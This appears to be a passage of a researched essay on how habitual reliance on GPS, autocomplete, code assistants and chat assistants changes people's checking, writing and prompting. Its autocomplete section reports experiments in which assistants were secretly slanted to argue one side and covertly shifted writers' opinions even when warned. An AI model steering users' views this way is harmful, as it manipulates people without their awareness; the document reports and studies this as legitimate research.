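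Single-vehicle collisions made up 57% of the crashes, compared with 15% in a sample of US police reports. Many of the vehicles hit low bridges or got into trouble on roads too narrow for them. These patterns suggest that navigation contributed to many of the crashes.

The reports on about 120 incidents gave enough detail to identify a technological cause. In 64 of these incidents, the map was missing information about a road or had it wrong. The map nearly always showed the road itself but lacked its width or surface (30 incidents), the clearance under a bridge (17) or some other detail. Lin and colleagues infer that companies add roads to their maps faster than they add the details needed for safe routing.

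In 18 other incidents, the instructions or display were at fault. One woman, told at night to take the first left at a roundabout, turned onto a freeway exit ramp and died driving the wrong way. Route preferences played a part in another 18. A Canadian couple chose the "shortest path" across rural Nevada and were stranded for 49 days, during which the husband died.

Some of the harm did not involve wrong directions. Distraction played a part in 21 fatal incidents, nearly half the total. In five of these, the driver was using a nonessential feature, such as zooming in on the map. In a driving simulator, Kun, Medenica and colleagues (2009) found that drivers with a map display spent less time looking at the road than drivers with spoken directions only. The harm formula leaves out this kind of accident, because a perfectly accurate device can still distract the driver.

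Losing one's mental map can't explain most of these incidents. Among the reports that made clear whether the driver was local, 78% involved drivers from outside the area, who would have had little mental map of it to lose. A driver with a good sense of direction still wouldn't know the height of a bridge. That sense would have been more useful to the driver in Belgium who set out for a nearby train station and ended up in Croatia, but the foreign road signs could also have alerted her. In most of these cases, attention to the road probably matters more than memory for places. However, Lin and colleagues did not compare new and experienced users, so their corpus can't show that attention fades with use.

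### No rate per mile and no paper-map baseline

Newspapers tend to report deaths and bizarre mistakes, which makes such incidents look more typical than they are. They also miss fatal crashes in which nobody knew that navigation had played a part. Lin and colleagues don't know what share of all GPS-related incidents they found. The corpus also has no count of uneventful trips, so it can't be used to calculate incidents per mile or to tell whether drivers with paper maps would have done better. The high share of visitors is hard to interpret for the same reason. Unfamiliar roads may be more dangerous, but people also use GPS more when they are away from home.

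Small studies comparing GPS with paper directions favor GPS. Lee and Cheng, researchers in Taiwan, had 16 drivers use satellite navigation and 16 use paper maps. According to iTnews' *Satnav means safer, greener driving, says study*, trips with satellite navigation were about 7% shorter in towns and 2% shorter in rural areas, and drivers with paper maps changed course more often. Kun and colleagues also describe GPS devices as less distracting than paper directions. But we can't tell from ordinary trips whether drivers with GPS or paper maps are more likely to end up on a logging road in the snow.

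Even a crash rate per mile wouldn't be enough, because people with GPS may drive more. In the study by Morrissey and colleagues, GPS users drove about 6,900 miles a year and other drivers about 5,500. With the same risk per mile, the users would have about 26% more crashes a year, but they would also have made the extra journeys. Among people with weaker orientation scores, users drove about 6,400 miles and non-users about 5,000. GPS may make it possible for some of these people to visit a friend. The difference in mileage may also arise because people who already drive a lot have more reason to use GPS.

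### A rare error in a usually reliable guide

Suppose a navigation device directs a truck toward a bridge that is too low on 1 trip in 10,000, because its map lacks the bridge's clearance. A sign in front of the bridge shows the clearance. Drivers who read signs catch 95% of these errors, while drivers who have come to rely on the device catch 60%.

In a million trips, the device makes this error 100 times, which leads to 5 crashes in the first group and 40 in the second. If a crash costs $20,000, the expected harm is 10 cents a trip for the first group and 80 cents for the second. Halving the number of map errors would still leave the second group with 20 crashes. To get back to 5, the map company would have to cut the error rate to 1 trip in 80,000.

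All these numbers are invented. None of these studies counted how many signs drivers read before and after years of using GPS, but Lin and colleagues cite an ethnographic study by Leshed and colleagues (2008), which found that drivers using GPS became disengaged from their surroundings.

A driver would have trouble learning the true error rate from experience. Someone who makes 500 trips a year would meet this error about once in 20 years, and after ten years about 6 in 10 such drivers would not have met it. Those drivers couldn't tell from experience whether the device ever makes the error. The well-informed worker in Lijo's model of checking, described earlier, knows how often the system fails, but a truck driver has to learn it from other sources, such as news reports or a colleague's accident.

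Errors also cluster in unusual conditions. Lin and colleagues found more strandings than expected on dirt roads, especially in bad weather. Suppose a device gives dangerous directions on 1 trip in 100,000 on main roads but 1 in 100 on dirt roads after heavy rain. A driver who has only used it on main roads may trust it the right amount for those roads, but would underestimate the danger a thousandfold by trusting it as much on a muddy track. In one of the incidents, a British couple and their children followed what they took to be a shortcut in Australia and were stranded for four days on an unpaved road that rain had turned to mud.

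### Changes that would make navigation safer

Some of Lin and colleagues' proposals would reduce errors without requiring drivers to do anything. Map companies could leave out roads until they know the surface and clearance. Routing software could account for the vehicle and the weather, so it doesn't send an ordinary car down a dirt road after a storm.

Lin and colleagues consider it ineffective to give drivers a blanket warning, such as a startup message to pay attention to their surroundings. Drivers see the same message before every safe trip, so they become habituated to it. The researchers prefer warnings tied to a particular choice, such as telling a driver who selects the shortest route that it crosses unsafe territory.

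They also propose that the device ask the driver to look around and confirm that the car is on a legal road when its measured position keeps disagreeing with the map. Devices commonly shift the car's displayed position to the nearest road, which may have reassured three people who were driving along railroad tracks. Drivers might keep taking such requests seriously because they would be rare, but if the device asked on every trip, drivers would soon ignore it as they do the startup message.

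None of these changes would rebuild a mental map. To do that, Dahmani and Bohbot, like Morrissey and colleagues, suggest adding landmarks to the directions, for example "turn left at the church". The driver still gets a direct answer but has to look at the street to follow it. Morrissey and colleagues cite an experiment by Wunderlich and Gramann (2021) in which landmark directions helped people learn an unfamiliar place. Handing the whole task back would be riskier because it requires a driver who can still navigate, and a breakdown hands it back without anyone choosing to. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of the Inuit in northern Canada, who traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrifts and stars. The direct route on a GPS device is rarely the best one there because it ignores whether the ground is safe, and relying too heavily on the device can be fatal if it fails.

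Lin and colleagues also propose separate modes for visitors and locals. In visitor mode, the device would choose simpler routes and disable extras such as restaurant searches until the car stops. The mode would depend on how well the driver knows the place. If it depended only on years of GPS use, an experienced user who has just arrived in a strange country might lose these protections.

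## Autocomplete: accepting suggested words and the views they carry

Autocomplete, software that predicts the next words, often suggests an ending to a sentence before the writer has decided how to finish it. The suggestion can therefore influence what the writer says as well as how fast they type it.

Autocomplete combines two of the four behaviors. It gives a direct answer before the writer asks, and it requires confirmation, because a suggestion usually enters the text only when the writer presses a key. This confirmation doesn't fully protect writers, because some approve suggestions without reading them closely, and in experiments the suggestions influenced even people who rejected them all.

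### One keystroke to accept

Phone keyboards usually show three likely next words above the keys and update them after every tap. Email programs and code editors often show a single longer continuation after the cursor. Accepting a suggestion takes one tap or one press of the tab key. To reject it, the writer can keep typing, but by then they have probably read it and have to keep in mind the words they were going to use.

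*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) draws on earlier research to explain why this takes effort. People choose many of their words as they write, and new text on a screen attracts their attention. An irrelevant suggestion can disrupt what they are holding in mind, while a relevant one can displace the word they would have thought of. Some earlier studies found that suggestions didn't speed up typing, perhaps because reading them took as long as the taps they saved.

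### Shorter captions with less detail

Arnold and colleagues asked 109 people to each caption 12 photographs on a touchscreen. For four photographs the keyboard always showed three suggested words, for four it never did, and for four it showed them only when its predictions were likely enough to be right. The researchers asked for specific and accurate captions and promised a bonus for the best ones. They counted a word as predictable if the keyboard would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter. They applied the same test to captions written without suggestions so that they could compare all three conditions.

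| Suggestions | Words per caption | Predictable words | Unpredictable words | Captions with a typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 14.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 73 of 436 |
| Always shown | 13.9 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 24 of 436 |
| Shown only when confident | 13.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 | 27 of 436 |

When suggestions were always visible, people used 1.1 fewer unpredictable words per caption (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6), or about a sixth of the total. The keyboard's predictions did not depend on the picture, so they reflected what captions usually contain, and the words people left out were more likely to be specific to that photograph. In an exploratory analysis, captions written with suggestions also seemed to have fewer adjectives, especially color words.

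Arnold and colleagues propose two explanations. People may skip a word when the keyboard suggests the one after it. For example, someone about to write "green tennis court" might see "tennis", tap it and leave out "green". In 69% of captions written without suggestions, the keyboard would have offered the word after next at least once. People may also substitute a predictable word for a more exact one, such as "man" for "hitter". Laziness alone doesn't explain the results, because people wrote their longest captions without suggestions, when they had to type every letter.

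The suggestions also helped the participants, who typed faster on average and left far fewer typos, though the fastest typists gained little or no speed. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they chose the one that always showed suggestions in 206 answers and the one without any in 20. A missing adjective isn't an error either, so the formula for expected harm doesn't count it. But a writer who rereads the caption is unlikely to notice that it's missing, because nothing on the screen is wrong.

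### An assistant that argues for one side

Single words carry little opinion, but a suggestion of a sentence or two can contain an argument. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest were split into two groups and had an assistant based on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The researchers secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue that social media is good and the other group's to argue that it is bad. When a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key.

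Independent judges then classified the opinion in each sentence. People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The assistants also affected answers to a survey after the task, in which 45% of people with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The assistants probably changed what people wrote more than what they believed, since they shifted opinions in the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations and survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19.

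Some of this shift came from haste. The assistant shifted posts by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1 when people finished in under 160 seconds, but by only 0.20 when they took four to six minutes. But people wrote 63% of their sentences without any help from the assistant and took only 11.5% entirely from its suggestions.

Few people recognized the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable. This slant is harder to catch than a false reference or a missing bridge height, because each suggestion may be a fair point and the writer has to notice that all of them favor the same side.

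The experiment was limited to one topic and used a strong slant, which the researchers chose to see what was possible. They also asked about people's original opinions only after the writing task, when the assistant might already have affected the answers.

### Why a warning did not help

Members of the same team, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, addressed some of these limits in two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favored it, while others read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without help. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with unaided writing. It also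 had a stronger effect than the list, so its influence came from more than the information in the arguments.

Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. Because these people chose to accept nothing, they may have differed from the others to begin with, but that probably doesn't explain the shift. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none would be expected to hold views further from the assistant's. In the terms of the harm formula, these people caught every biased suggestion, but rejecting them didn't fully protect the writers.

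The second experiment involved 1,097 people and four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers measured opinions weeks before the writing task so they could compare each person's answers before and after it. People who wrote with the biased assistant moved toward its position, while unaided writers did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Dolan reports that neither approach reduced the shift. The participants were divided among several conditions, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

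The warning appears to have been fairly direct. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that they told people the AI would be, or had been, biased. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* compares the warning to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Habituation can't easily explain why the warning failed, because participants had no time to get used to it. It more likely failed because it gave them little to do. People can look up a doubtful reference, but they may still find an argument persuasive when they know it is one-sided.

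Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might work better beside each biased suggestion. That could help new users, but people who write with autocomplete all day would see it hundreds of times and might stop noticing it. The developer would also have to know which suggestions were biased, and could then leave them out instead.

### Smart Compose and gendered pronouns

Google had already blocked all suggestions containing a gendered pronoun in Smart Compose, the feature that completes sentences in Gmail. *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*, a Reuters article published by Global News, reports that in January 2018 a company researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week" and the software suggested asking, "Do you want to meet him?" *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019), Google's paper on the system, adds that it suggested "her" for a nurse. The team tried several workarounds before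 blocking the pronouns, but none was both free of bias and worth using.

Google's block on gendered pronouns in Smart Compose became public in November 2018, but Google says in Mashable's *Google got rid of Smart Compose pronouns because humans are sexist* that the block was in place when the feature launched that May. Users therefore never lost a suggestion they had come to rely on. The block affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have made a suggestion.

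Google's managers told Reuters that the company acted because the software might get someone's sex or gender identity wrong and offend users. A user who read the suggestion before accepting it would usually catch a wrong pronoun, since someone meeting an investor usually knows whether the investor is a man. But the suggestion could still offend that user, so careful checking wouldn't prevent the harm the managers described.

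Unlike a warning, the block nevertheless protects people who don't read suggestions, whether they have used Gmail for a day or ten years. Everyone else only has to type a few extra letters. It worked because the team could list the words it wanted to exclude. But a one-sided argument about the death penalty can consist entirely of ordinary words, so a developer would have to judge the opinions in the suggestions, and people disagree about what counts as balanced. Leaving out "him" and "her" may also slightly steer writers toward sentences that don't need those words.

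### Programmers' first months with Copilot

None of these experiments shows what happens when people accept suggestions every day for months. Code editors provide better records of long-term use. GitHub Copilot, released to the public in 2022, suggests lines or whole functions as a programmer types, and GitHub logs whether the programmer accepts them.

*Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) analyzed data from 934,533 Copilot users. According to *GitHub*, an ITPro news article about the analysis, users accepted 28.9% of suggestions in their first three months, 32.1% in the next three and nearly 34% in the sixth month. These figures are dated because they describe an early Copilot that ran on GPT-3.5, but they still show how behavior changed as people kept using the tool.

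Dohmke worked for GitHub, and the paper presents the rise as growing trust and a growing benefit. Programmers may have learned when Copilot was useful and how to write code that prompted better suggestions. Alternatively, the software may have improved, or people who disliked its suggestions may have stopped using it. A shift toward less active programmers, who accepted more suggestions, probably wasn't the main cause. The least active fifth accepted 31.9%, compared with 26.2% for the most active fifth, but the overall rate reached nearly 34% in the sixth month.

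A rise in GitHub's acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that programmers are checking less, because the rate can also rise when the suggestions improve. Suppose a programmer at first accepts 29 of every 100 suggestions, of which 25 are right and 4 are wrong, and six months later accepts 34. Those 34 might be 30 right and 4 wrong if the software has improved, or 25 right and 9 wrong if the programmer has become less careful.

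Programmers can also accept a suggestion first and examine it afterwards. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that users of that tool initially accepted 65.92% of suggestions. They later deleted, or rewrote by half or more, about a quarter of the suggestions they had accepted. Excluding those lowers the acceptance rate to 49.08%.

Companies' acceptance rates are hard to compare. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) reports 22% for about 16,000 developers at Meta, but counts only suggestions shown for at least three-quarters of a second. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Dasdan, Bakal and colleagues, 2025) reports 33% among more than 400 developers. That is close to GitHub's sixth-month figure from two years earlier, so it gives no sign that acceptance kept climbing, though the people and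 the software were different.

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (January 2026) offers some support for the idea that accepting is a habit. It found that developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted more suggestions, and a larger share of them, in the past. Acceptance was also more likely in projects with high past acceptance. The project pattern suggests that the kind of code matters too, since some projects may involve more routine work that is easy to predict.

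### What programmers do after accepting

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared logs from October 2022 to October 2024 for 400 programmers who came to use an AI assistant regularly and 400 who never used it. Both groups typed and deleted more over time, but the increases were larger among the assistant's users. Their typing increased by 587 characters a month and their deletions by about 102, compared with 75 and 7.6 for non-users. That is about 17 additional deletions per 100 additional characters for users and 10 for non-users.

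The users evidently changed some of their code, but the logs don't show whether they were removing the assistant's errors, changing their minds or fixing their own typing. The researchers don't claim that the assistant caused the difference, and the comparison group may have used other AI tools. In a separate survey of 62 developers by Sergeyuk and colleagues, 61.3% said their reliance on AI tools had grown since they first adopted them, while 14.5% said it had fallen.

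Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, tracked suggestions after 1,141 developers had accepted them. Developers abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes. Most suggestions either stayed almost intact or disappeared entirely, and in 36% of cases the developer's own additions made up less than 5% of the final code. Editing dropped steeply after the first 15 minutes. Developers therefore seem to decide quickly whether to keep a suggestion, and if they keep one that contains an error, the error may remain for a long time. Some suggestions may also stay intact because they are correct.

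What people look for affects which errors they catch. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) surveyed users of next-edit suggestions, which propose a programmer's next change to existing code. Only 28.6% said they always reviewed these thoroughly, and 32% said they skimmed them or rarely examined them. More than half accepted suggestions because the code looked clean. While 57.2% prioritized checking that the code worked as intended, only 12.3% explicitly checked its security. A programmer who runs the code will notice that a login page doesn't open, but may not notice that it accepts a wrong password.

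Other research describes more careful behavior. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), developers often treated suggestions as drafts and looked for outside evidence before trusting them. Several interviewees in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said that people review code more strictly when customers will use it than when it is internal or experimental. This is a sensible use of limited time, since errors in an experiment usually do less harm, but it becomes risky if experimental code later goes into a product without a second review.

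Many programmers now review more code than they write. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed engineers at two points in time, and they described a shift from producing code to supervising it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with code from agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves. These studies show that checking is uneven, but none of them measured whether the same programmers caught a smaller share of errors after a year than in their first week.

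### Whether the influence grows with use

The opinion experiments also leave open whether their effects accumulate, level off or disappear by the next morning. Suppose each writing session moves someone's opinion by 0.45 points on the five-point scale, and some fraction of the accumulated shift remains at the next session. The total shift would level off at 0.5 points if a tenth remained and at 0.9 if half did. If nine-tenths remained, it would head toward 4.5 points, which exceeds the scale's four-point width, so this simple model would stop applying before then. A one-session experiment can measure the 0.45-point shift but not the fraction that remains.

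Some evidence suggests that repetition matters. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. They did this 300 times, seeing a biased AI's answer after each judgment. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgments became more biased. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people writing an essay with a chat assistant to rate their trust in it and their confidence in themselves after each exchange. Trust generally rose and confidence generally fell. People whose confidence fell were more likely to ask the assistant to edit the text directly. But the first experiment tested judgments of faces rather than writing, half the participants in the second spent less than 23 minutes writing, and either change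 might fade between sessions.

Jakesch and colleagues found that, within a session, their assistant influenced people's first sentences about as much as their last. This suggests that it affected each sentence as people wrote it rather than gradually persuading them. If so, much of the effect on writing might end when the suggestions stop.

Regular users of predictive text may keep at least some of their ability to write in more detail without it. Many of the participants who hadn't used suggestions in a practice round said they used them often or almost always on their own phones, yet participants as a group wrote more detailed captions without suggestions. We can't tell whether they would have written even better if they had never used predictive text.

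The total effect could be smaller in everyday use than in the opinion experiments. The researchers slanted nearly every suggestion toward one side of one question, and most people rarely write about topics like fracking. Users may also learn to ignore poor suggestions, as Google's users learned to ignore poor ads. A milder slant could still matter if it recurs in ordinary messages, as the pronoun suggested for an investor would have.

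Naaman tells Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI for help, a precaution that doesn't depend on how these questions are settled. Software could support this by suggesting changes only after the writer finishes a paragraph. However, people would have to type most of the words themselves, and the caption writers strongly preferred the keyboard that saved them typing.

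## Prompting habits in chat assistants

Autocomplete supplies words, but a chat assistant starts with an empty box, so users have to find their own way of asking. Many develop a prompting convention, meaning wording or an approach they reuse across tasks, such as opening with "please" or telling the assistant to act as an expert. In chat logs, most people appear to settle into a few conventions early, so developers may not be able to count on long-term users to supply more of the context an assistant needs.

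### How wording settles

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. The sessions come from WildChat, a public collection of chats by people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and agreed to share their conversations. The researchers looked only at the first message of each session, before any reply could influence how the user wrote.

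Comparing whole messages would mostly show that people ask for different things on different days, so the researchers used a version of the data that splits each message into up to four parts: the request, any supporting context, any role for the assistant to play, and the remaining wording. In "Please write a program that sorts names. It's for a school project," the request is to write the program, the second sentence is context, and only "please" counts as remaining wording.

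The researchers converted each part into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings were close together, and measured the distances between them. They ran most of this analysis on 2,032 regular users, who had at least ten sessions over at least 15 days. These users brought new tasks at a steady rate, but most of their new wordings came in the first three to five sessions. In the researchers' fitted curves, the average user had tried about 4 kinds of request and 2 of wording after five sessions, and about 14 and 3.5 after twenty. The trend toward more similar messages disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each user's sessions, so it wasn't just a result of having more sessions to compare.

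Practice made each user's wording more consistent, but users did not converge on a shared expert style.

Phrases from a user's first five sessions also recurred much more often later. Zhu and colleagues tested 13 words and phrases and found ratios from 5.7 to 49.4. The table shows some of them, along with the letter "b", which they included as a comparison because it has no meaning on its own.

| Word or letter | Frequency in later sessions if used in the first five | Frequency if not | Ratio |
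|---|---|---|---|
| "hi" | 21% | 0.4% | 49.4 |
| "act" | 17% | 0.4% | 39.8 |
| "help" | 17% | 1.0% | 16.3 |
| "please" | 29% | 2.5% | 11.5 |
| "I" | 23% | 4.0% | 5.7 |
| the letter "b" | 9.7% | 4.3% | 2.2 |

These ratios don't show that early sessions create the habit, and the researchers make no causal claim. Someone may write "please" in the first session and the fortieth because they are polite. The researchers tried to account for this with a statistical model that gave each user a separate baseline, and early use still predicted later use. But each user's early use of a phrase is also fixed, so the model can't fully separate the effect of the first sessions from how the person already wrote.

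The distinction matters for their main proposal, which is to show new users several ways of asking before habits form. That could work well if the first sessions shape the habit, but it would do less for people who already have one when they start.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that people stop exploring partly because assistants give a passable answer to almost any prompt. Someone who gets a mediocre summary may assume it's the best the software can do. Early search engines at least highlighted the matching keywords, but a chat assistant doesn't show what a different prompt would have produced.

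### Small changes among Copilot users

Hicke and Tomlinson also found that habits were stable in their study of 11,905 Bing Copilot users, described earlier. To identify new users, they excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the three months before the study period. They then divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first with the last. The average sentence length of messages, their measure of complexity, rose by 6–10%. The rise across all users was about three times as large. The researchers traced it to newcomers by comparing people who had used Copilot on only one to four days but had started at different times. The most active users also differed from the least active from early on, by about ten times as much as individual users changed over time.

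Sentence length is a crude measure of skill, because a user who learns to give the essential facts in fewer words would appear to have become less skilled.

The measure of whether users completed their tasks is weaker still. It rose by only 0–2% within users, but it relied on labels from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. To check the labels, Hicke and Tomlinson each classified a sample of 300 WildChat conversations. They agreed on only 62%, with a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of their disagreement concerned conversations with no concrete task, such as those where the user only said "Hi". The model's kappa was 0.29 with one researcher and 0.12 with the other. With labels this unreliable, the small rise doesn't rule out that users became more successful.

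Both sets of logs are from 2023 and 2024, so they can't show whether people learn more from today's far more capable assistants.

### Whether experienced Claude users learned to prompt

Data from Claude in February 2026 seem to show more learning. As described earlier, people who had signed up at least six months before had successful conversations somewhat more often than newer users, even on the same narrow task. Anthropic also found that they less often handed over a task with little further input, and more often worked through several versions with Claude. With each additional year since signup, users' prompts required almost one more year of schooling to understand.

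Early adopters may have had these strengths from the start. Users who asked for help with AI research and startup fundraising had among the longest average tenures, while those who asked for haikus and sports scores had among the shortest. Comparing people within the same task removes some of this difference, but two people who ask Claude to value a company may still know very different amounts about finance.

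Users who understand their task seem to get better results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software. Claude rated how well each user understood the task. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with intermediate knowledge or better. But the rating partly depended on how precisely people gave directions, so it doesn't cleanly separate subject knowledge from skill at prompting.

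Survivorship bias could also produce the gap if people who get poor results are more likely to quit. The coding data show such a tendency within single sessions, with novices abandoning 19% of sessions that ran into trouble and everyone else abandoning 5–7%.

The Claude results may still reflect some learning that the other studies would miss. Zhu and colleagues examined only opening messages, but a user may learn to correct the assistant after its first attempt. According to Anthropic, Stanford University researchers who analyzed Claude conversations found that this back-and-forth often led to better results. But moderately active Copilot users sent fewer messages per conversation over time, perhaps because they got good answers sooner or because they settled for worse ones.

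### Adapting to a better model

Switching to a new model can change how people write prompts. When GPT-4 became available on the WildChat site, 246 users of GPT-3.5 tried it and had more than three sessions with each model. Their last prompts to GPT-3.5 were worded very similarly, but their first prompts to GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a new user's early prompts differ from each other. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the switch led users to explore again. However, these users chose GPT-4 through a separate entrance, so they knew the model had changed. People may explore less when a company updates an assistant without telling them. It is also unclear from the logs whether the new prompts worked better.

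For *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture with an image generator, making at least ten attempts. They randomly assigned each person OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without saying which. People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the picture and wrote prompts 24% longer.

The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. The newer model produced better images from the old prompts, but this accounted for only about half of the total gain. The other half came from people adapting their prompts to DALL-E 3. The adapted prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, so people had learned what the newer model could do with more detailed prompts.

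This result need not conflict with the chat logs, because participants could see the target beside each attempt and the top fifth won an $8 bonus. Someone who asks a chat assistant for advice has no correct answer to compare it with. The experiment lasted only one session of up to 25 minutes, so it doesn't show whether people keep adapting. Jahani and colleagues warn that people who tailor their prompts too closely to one version of a model may find it harder to adjust to the next.

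The researchers also tested whether software could adapt prompts for people. For a third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before it reached DALL-E 3, without the participants' knowledge. This reduced the gain from the better model by 58%, often because the rewrites added irrelevant details or changed the meaning.

### A terse request with missing context

A chat assistant also has to fill in details when a request is short. If someone types "write letter ending my lease", the assistant must guess whether the person is the tenant or the landlord, where they live, and how much notice the lease requires.

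In this invented case, the assistant assumes one month's notice, which is wrong for 20 of 100 people. New users aren't sure what the assistant knows, so they compare the letter with their lease, and 15 of those 20 catch the mistake. Long-term users have received many usable letters from equally short requests, and only 5 of 20 catch it. The same direct answer leaves 5 errors uncaught among new users and 15 among long-term users. Each uncaught error could cost a month's rent.

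A general reminder to check local law would probably not help the second group much. A more useful caution would state the guess, for example "This letter assumes one month's notice." The user then has only one fact to check in the lease, though they still have to read the caution and look that fact up.

The assistant could instead ask how much notice the lease requires. This takes a little of all 100 people's time to prevent up to 20 errors, which is worthwhile when a mistake costs a month's rent but not when the user wants a haiku. Users can't answer the question with a reflexive click, as they can with an approval prompt, although they can still guess. Telling users to write the letter themselves would also keep the assistant from guessing, but it only helps people who know how to write it or will find out.

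Anthropic puts part of the responsibility on the user by advising people, in its prompting guide, to think of Claude as "a brilliant but new employee who lacks context". The advice is sensible, but it appears in documentation for developers, and judging by the chat logs, most people probably won't change an established habit on their own.

According to Anthropic, Stanford researchers found that in more than half of the Claude conversations they studied, users delegated tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo.

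Short requests also become riskier when people move from chat to agents. In Claude chat and Cowork, Claude's agent for office tasks, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. Anthropic reports that the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Someone used to supplying missing facts along the way may give the agent too little information at the start. Experienced users of coding agents also more often let them act without approval, which removes another chance to correct a wrong guess.

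### An old role prompt and a newer model

A user's wording can also stay the same while its effect changes. People often assign a role, as in "Act as an accountant and add up these invoices." A copy of Anthropic's prompting guide on the website Kuware (2026) still recommends roles because they focus Claude's "behavior and tone", but a role doesn't specify which checks the assistant should make.

The difference matters because newer models can follow instructions more literally. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models for "more precise instruction following" than earlier models, and advised customers who missed the earlier models' "above and beyond" behavior to ask for it explicitly.

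Suppose an older assistant responds to the accountant prompt by adding up the invoices and pointing out that one appears twice. After a year of this, the user assumes that if the assistant doesn't mention a problem, there isn't one. A newer assistant gives the correct total for the same list, in the tone of an accountant, but doesn't mention the duplicate because the user didn't ask about it, so the user pays the invoice twice. Someone without that expectation might have checked the list first. The prompt "Add up these invoices and list any duplicates" would protect both users better with either model.

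A newer model could also do better with the old prompt and find duplicates that its predecessor missed, but the user can't tell from the prompt which will happen. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to treat a technique that names a model as measured on that model, and it covers prompts designed for earlier models separately.

Anthropic has had to revise its own instructions too. It used to tell Claude to write no comments in code by default, because older models wrote many incorrect ones. That rule was wrong for some users and some complex code. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* explains that newer models don't need an explicit rule to decide when to write comments.

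Assigned roles appeared in fewer than 10% of the WildChat sessions, so this phrase affects a minority of users, but other conventions can become outdated in the same way. Zhu and colleagues note that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, people complained that their prompting strategies no longer worked as well. They recommend that after a major update, the assistant should adapt to users' established style and spare them unnecessary effort. In the invoice example, the assistant would keep mentioning duplicates, or at least ask whether to check for them.

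### Whose prompts are in the public logs

Developers use logs of real conversations, such as WildChat, to build tests and to fine-tune models (train them further on chosen examples). But Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users resemble the most active Copilot users more than the least active ones. Even among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot conversations, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. The researchers suspect this is because WildChat's chatbots ran on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which casual users have less reason to visit.

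Active users also have more weight in logs because they contribute more conversations. If 90 people have 2 conversations each and 10 people have 50 each, the 10 supply 500 of the 680 conversations, or 74%. A model tuned with equal weight on each conversation would learn mostly from a tenth of the users.

Automated use can distort the logs further. Hicke and Tomlinson examined conversations from a later, 4.8-million-conversation version of WildChat and found that 39% began with a long passage shared by at least 100 conversations. One of these templates, which told the model to act as a prompt writer for an image generator, appeared 145,547 times. Templates could make users' wording look more fixed than it is, though the most common ones mostly appeared after the period that Zhu and colleagues studied.

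A model tuned on these logs might work well for people who write detailed prompts and less well for someone who types "write letter ending my lease". If most of its training examples contain all the necessary context, the model gets little practice asking for missing details. This is an inference, since neither study tuned a model on WildChat and tested it with casual users.

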